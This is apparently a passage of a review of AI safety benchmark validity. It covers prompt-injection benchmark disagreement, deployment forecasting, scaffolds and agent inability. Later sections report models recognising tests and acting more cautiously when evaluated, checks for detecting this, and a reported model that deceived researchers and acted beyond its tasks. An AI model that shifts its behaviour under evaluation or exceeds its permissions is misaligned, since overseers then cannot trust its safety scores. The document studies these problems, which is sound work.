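$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

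where $S$ is found by adding up each model's ranks, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Unrelated rankings don't give 0 but $1/m$ on average, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, so there is no sign of agreement.

Some of this comes from a lack of discriminative power. Ten of the 12 models had no failures on InjecAgent's 50 cases, and among the 11 models used for $W$, Grok had the only failure. On AgentHarm, every model except Grok scored between 4% and 20%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of the ranking on these two benchmarks is therefore due to ties or chance.

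The AgentDojo results are harder to explain, because three leading models apparently followed every injected instruction there and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same risk. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo result is genuine, because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and because the models' order was similar in four of the benchmark's five settings. But this doesn't explain why the same models ignored the injected instructions on InjecAgent.

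A reversed score would also give a similar order in every setting. Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack rate as one minus its "security" figure. If that figure already counted successful attacks, the three models would have resisted every attack. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but the conclusion depends heavily on this one column. Recalculating $W$ from the rounded published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. Anyone citing the study as proof that agent benchmarks disagree should first check the stored transcripts.

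Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between safety on AgentHarm and the share of R-Judge's safe records labelled correctly. Their first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. Small groups of models can give misleading correlations. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

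AgentHarm and a set of StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should agree. They correlated at 0.72 after adjustment for capability, but the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests also used OpenAI models as judges, which could account for some of the agreement.

### Distinct risks or poor tests

Li and colleagues read their result as consistent with four independent kinds of safety. Desai and colleagues likewise don't treat low correlations as evidence that benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like safety may have many parts. They cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. These signs need not rise and fall together, so a low correlation between two of them would not mean that doctors measure either one badly.

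Low agreement between two benchmarks doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in either one if they claim to test different things. A model that refuses to commit fraud, for example, won't necessarily be as good at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page. But if two tests of privacy or two tests of prompt injection show low agreement, at least one test is faulty or the two define the risk differently. In either case, a reader can't treat the scores as interchangeable.

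Low correlations can also come from chance. If two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation between their scores is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Suppose a group of leading models has true unsafe rates that average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On 500 items, chance adds a standard error of about 0.44 points, so the reliability is $0.5^2/(0.5^2+0.44^2)$, or about 0.56. Two such benchmarks that measured the same property, with no error other than chance, would then correlate at only about 0.56. A researcher should therefore check each benchmark's reliability, for example by comparing the scores from two halves of its items, before concluding that the benchmarks measure different things.

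High correlations can mislead too. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusal while OR-Bench-Hard penalizes it, and the average correlation among their scores is −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this to 0.78 and makes a ranking based on the average of the three benchmarks much easier to reproduce from 25 items. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused every request, harmful or harmless, would get the highest possible score.

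## How test conditions affect what scores say about real use

A benchmark has predictive validity if models that do better on it also give fewer unsafe answers to real users. Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and both predict poorly how the models behave after release. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, a short test can reproduce a full benchmark's scores even if nobody has shown that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

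Evidence of predictive validity is scarce because it requires failure rates from real use, which usually only the developer can measure. The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI.

### Benchmark scores and failures after release

Williams and colleagues studied three model updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in nine categories of disallowed content. For each of the 27 combinations, they checked whether results on OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts moved in the same direction as the failure rate in ChatGPT. The directions matched in 16 cases, compared with the 13 or 14 expected from random guessing. Results from simulated deployment, in which the new model continues real conversations, matched in 20.

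The simulation's larger lead, 92% against 54%, comes from only 13 cases, those where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the benchmark in 7. Much of the benchmark's disadvantage came from a ceiling effect in one category. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the benchmark 7.

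| Update | Category | Unsafe answers on the benchmark | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Even when the benchmark rate moved in the same direction as the rate in real use, it was a poor guide to the size of the change. For hate, the benchmark rate rose by about a third while the rate in use more than tripled. At the next update, the benchmark rate fell to less than a seventh of its earlier level, but the rate in use only halved.

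These comparisons are few and partly noisy. The benchmark and the simulation differed in five of the 13 cases, all in the simulation's favour (exact McNemar test, p = 0.06). All five came from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. The failure rates in real use are also uncertain, because a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 replies means about two failures.

A simpler forecast is that every failure rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

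The same GPT-5 grader labelled the simulated and the real replies, which could also make the simulation look more accurate than it is. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.02% of safe replies, it would add about 20 false alarms per 100,000 to both rates, more than the measured rate in several categories. The two rates would then agree partly because they contained the same errors.

### Forecasts from public conversations

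Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

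The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They are too imprecise to check a strict limit, but they can separate common failures from rare ones because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. Rates on WildChat were less useful for ranking models. Within a category, their average rank correlation with the models' rates in ChatGPT was 0.57.

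For the six categories of failure connected with tools and long tasks, such as misrepresenting what work the model had completed, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained few of the situations in which these failures arise.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat prompts to compare models from four developers. For 11 of these models, the ranking correlated at 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for deception and other serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may indicate something about its behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals. The result doesn't establish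 predictive validity for the other developers' models, because OpenAI has no failure rates from their use.

### Weighting failures by how often people make each request

The benchmark's unsafe rates were also far higher than those in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the benchmark's hate prompts, but OpenAI's grader found hateful content in only 0.039% of its replies to users. A large gap is expected, partly because most users never ask for anything hateful.

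One way to bring a benchmark closer to real use is to weight each category by how often people make that kind of request. If $w_k$ is the share of requests in category $k$ and $u_k$ is the model's unsafe rate for such requests, the overall rate is

$$U = \sum_k w_k\,u_k.$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. For each category, they multiply the share of AIR 2024 benchmark requests the model did not refuse by the category's frequency in WildChat. Two of their four published results don't match this formula.

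| Category | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Published result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The corrected figures reverse the order of the last two categories. In 100,000 requests, the model would fail to refuse about 900 requests for sexual content and 150 for violence or extremism, whereas the published figures imply about 120 and 1,150. A developer who wanted to reduce the total number of failures and relied on the published figures would work on the wrong category first.

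The correction strengthens Yu and colleagues' argument. Claude 3 Haiku refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but sexual content still accounts for about 85% of the expected failures in the four categories because people ask for it much more often.

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that benchmark prompts in a category are about as difficult as users' requests in that category. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, although some may be harmless. Weighting by frequency gives almost no weight to rare requests that could do severe harm, such as those for help with a biological weapon. To estimate expected harm, an evaluator would also have to multiply each term by a severity weight.

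### The software around the model

Most benchmarks send a prompt straight to the model and score the reply. Many products instead run the model inside a scaffold, software that might give it tools, split up its task or have a second model check its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

The study tested six models on four benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy can revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results. The benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), popular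 misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusal and over-refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. The largest drop Gringras highlights was 37.8 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA under map-reduce.

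The averages obscure large changes in opposite directions. The multi-agent scaffold lowered BBQ scores by about 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce barely changed the average score of the five models tested, but it changed some models' scores greatly.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, asked directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
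| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first place to third, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.5. A buyer who chose Opus for its direct score and then ran it in this scaffold would have done better with GPT-5.2.

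Part of the score loss under map-reduce is due more to test format than to the models' safety. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple-choice tests, and when the scaffold split up a question, the model calls that handled the parts rarely included the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery.

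Scoring also contributed to Opus's loss. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if the program could not find a choice in it, which happened for 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce. Leaving out unreadable answers reduces the loss on these benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

Question format also affects scores when no scaffold splits up the question. Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form, and Opus replaced GPT-5.2 as the best model. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gap reflects changes in both the answers and the scorer.

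Scaffolds with the same name can affect scores differently. On the same 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points, while a version from LangChain, a widely used software library, showed the original question to every call and lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Evaluations should therefore test the exact configuration that users will get. The findings need independent replication because Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the evaluation software.

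### Whether one combined score is reliable

If models change places whenever the benchmark or scaffold changes, an average over all of them may say little about which model is safer. Generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics, measures this with a coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{n_s n_b}}.$$

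Here $\sigma^2_m$ is how much models differ in their overall safety. The other variances are how much the differences between models change from one scaffold to another ($ms$), from one benchmark to another ($mb$), and from one combination of scaffold and benchmark to another ($msb$). The last of these also includes random variation. The numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks are $n_s$ and $n_b$. $G$ is near 1 if models would keep their relative positions on a new set of benchmarks and scaffolds, and near 0 if their positions mostly reflect the set the evaluator used.

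Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251. Real differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in their average scores. Most of the error came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another.

But the 95% interval runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The estimate is imprecise because only five models had results on every benchmark. It also depends heavily on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was 0 before Gringras removed some faulty records.

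Gringras concludes that the data can't settle whether a combined score is reliable. A developer therefore couldn't use this combined score to justify a release decision, though the result doesn't prove that combined scores in general are worthless. More benchmarks would help. The projected coefficient with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks is 0.51, though this projection is based on the same five models.

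### When inability looks like safety

An agent can also avoid harm because it can't operate the software, as Llama-3.1-8B may have done on AgentHarm. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark that measures this problem directly.

One benchmark collects 700 moments from phone sessions in which the next action could cause harm. In one of these moments, a user has asked for a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Any other action, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen, counts as failed. Most other benchmarks would count a failed action as safe because no money was spent.

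| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Failed action | Not unsafe | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B scores 90.5% on a simple pass-or-fail measure, slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it took the safe action in only 19% of cases, and the other 71.5% counted as passes because it failed to do anything relevant. If a more capable version always took a relevant action and chose safely as often as AutoGLM does when it acts, it would act unsafely in 33% of cases.

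That projection is rough because AutoGLM may manage to act mainly on simple screens, where the safe choice could be easier or harder than average. The failed-action label is also an imperfect measure of inability. Failures became more common when the researchers removed the visual input, as expected, but changing the rules given to the agent also affected how often it failed.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee safer choices. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed about 53% of ordinary phone tasks, but Opus took the safe action more than three times as often at risky moments. A benchmark for agents should therefore report failed actions separately.

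### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt indicates a test. If it becomes more cautious, its score will overstate how safe it is in use. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, both in tests and in use. Model B gives unsafe answers to 3% of users' harmful requests, but to only 0.5% of the requests it recognises as test items. If model B recognises nearly all the test items, it will look safer than model A even though it is less safe in use.

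Models can often recognise tests easily. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The tests covered programming, mathematics, scheming and cheating, so the figures may differ for ordinary benchmarks of harmful requests.

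A model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an evaluation of its alignment. They found such signs in 1.2% to 26.8% of the records from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This suspicion also affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. Tests built from real conversations reduce the problem, since they kept all three of the study's measures of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

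The item response curves described earlier can also help to detect changed behaviour. If $P_j$ is the chance that a model at a given position passes item $j$, the log-likelihood of its results is

$$l = \sum_j \big[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The check subtracts the value expected for a model at that position and divides by the standard deviation. A very low result means an odd pattern, such as passing difficult items while failing easy ones.

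Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models whose instructions said that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models applied this caution to every request, while others applied it only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of unaltered models, the check caught 80% to 100% of the selective changes, depending on the wording of the instruction. It caught only 35% of the changes that applied to every request, because a model that is more cautious everywhere has much the same pattern as a genuinely safer model.

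Comparing a model's position with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform changes, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all changes. But the comparison only works if the earlier test measured the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that has been unusually cautious in every test would show no shift.

The false-alarm rate also limits how much a single flag can show. If 5% of the models an auditor examined behaved selectively and the pattern check caught 90% of them, only about a third of the flagged models would be real cases. The researchers also did not test models trained to evade such checks. Such models might keep their answers consistent enough to pass, so a clean result is weak evidence against deliberate evasion.

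### A release that internal tests stopped

Developers may act on pre-release tests even when nobody knows exactly how well those tests predict behaviour in use. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

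A benchmark of harmful requests could easily have missed these faults. A model can refuse 99% of such requests and still exceed its permissions while doing ordinary work. OpenAI says it has already used deployment simulation, which forecasts a model's behaviour in real use, to inform its safety measures and release decisions.

Stopping a release also prevents anyone from checking the tests' prediction, because a model that never reaches users has no failure rate in use. The tests might have prevented serious harm or raised a false alarm, and there is no production data to show which.

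Over many releases, this makes good tests look less predictive than they are. Suppose test scores and safety in use would correlate at $r$ if developers released every model, and that the released models' test scores have only a fraction $v$ of the full spread. The correlation among released models is then approximately

$$r' = \frac{r\,v}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2v^2}}.$$

Suppose test scores have a correlation of $r = 0.7$ with behavior in real use across all candidate models, and the standard deviation of scores among released models is half that among all candidates ($v = 0.5$). The correlation observed among released models is then only 0.44. Psychologists know this problem from hiring tests, where employers can measure the job performance only of the people they hired. Low predictive validity among released models can therefore mean that the tests are poor, or that they have already kept the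 worst models from being released.
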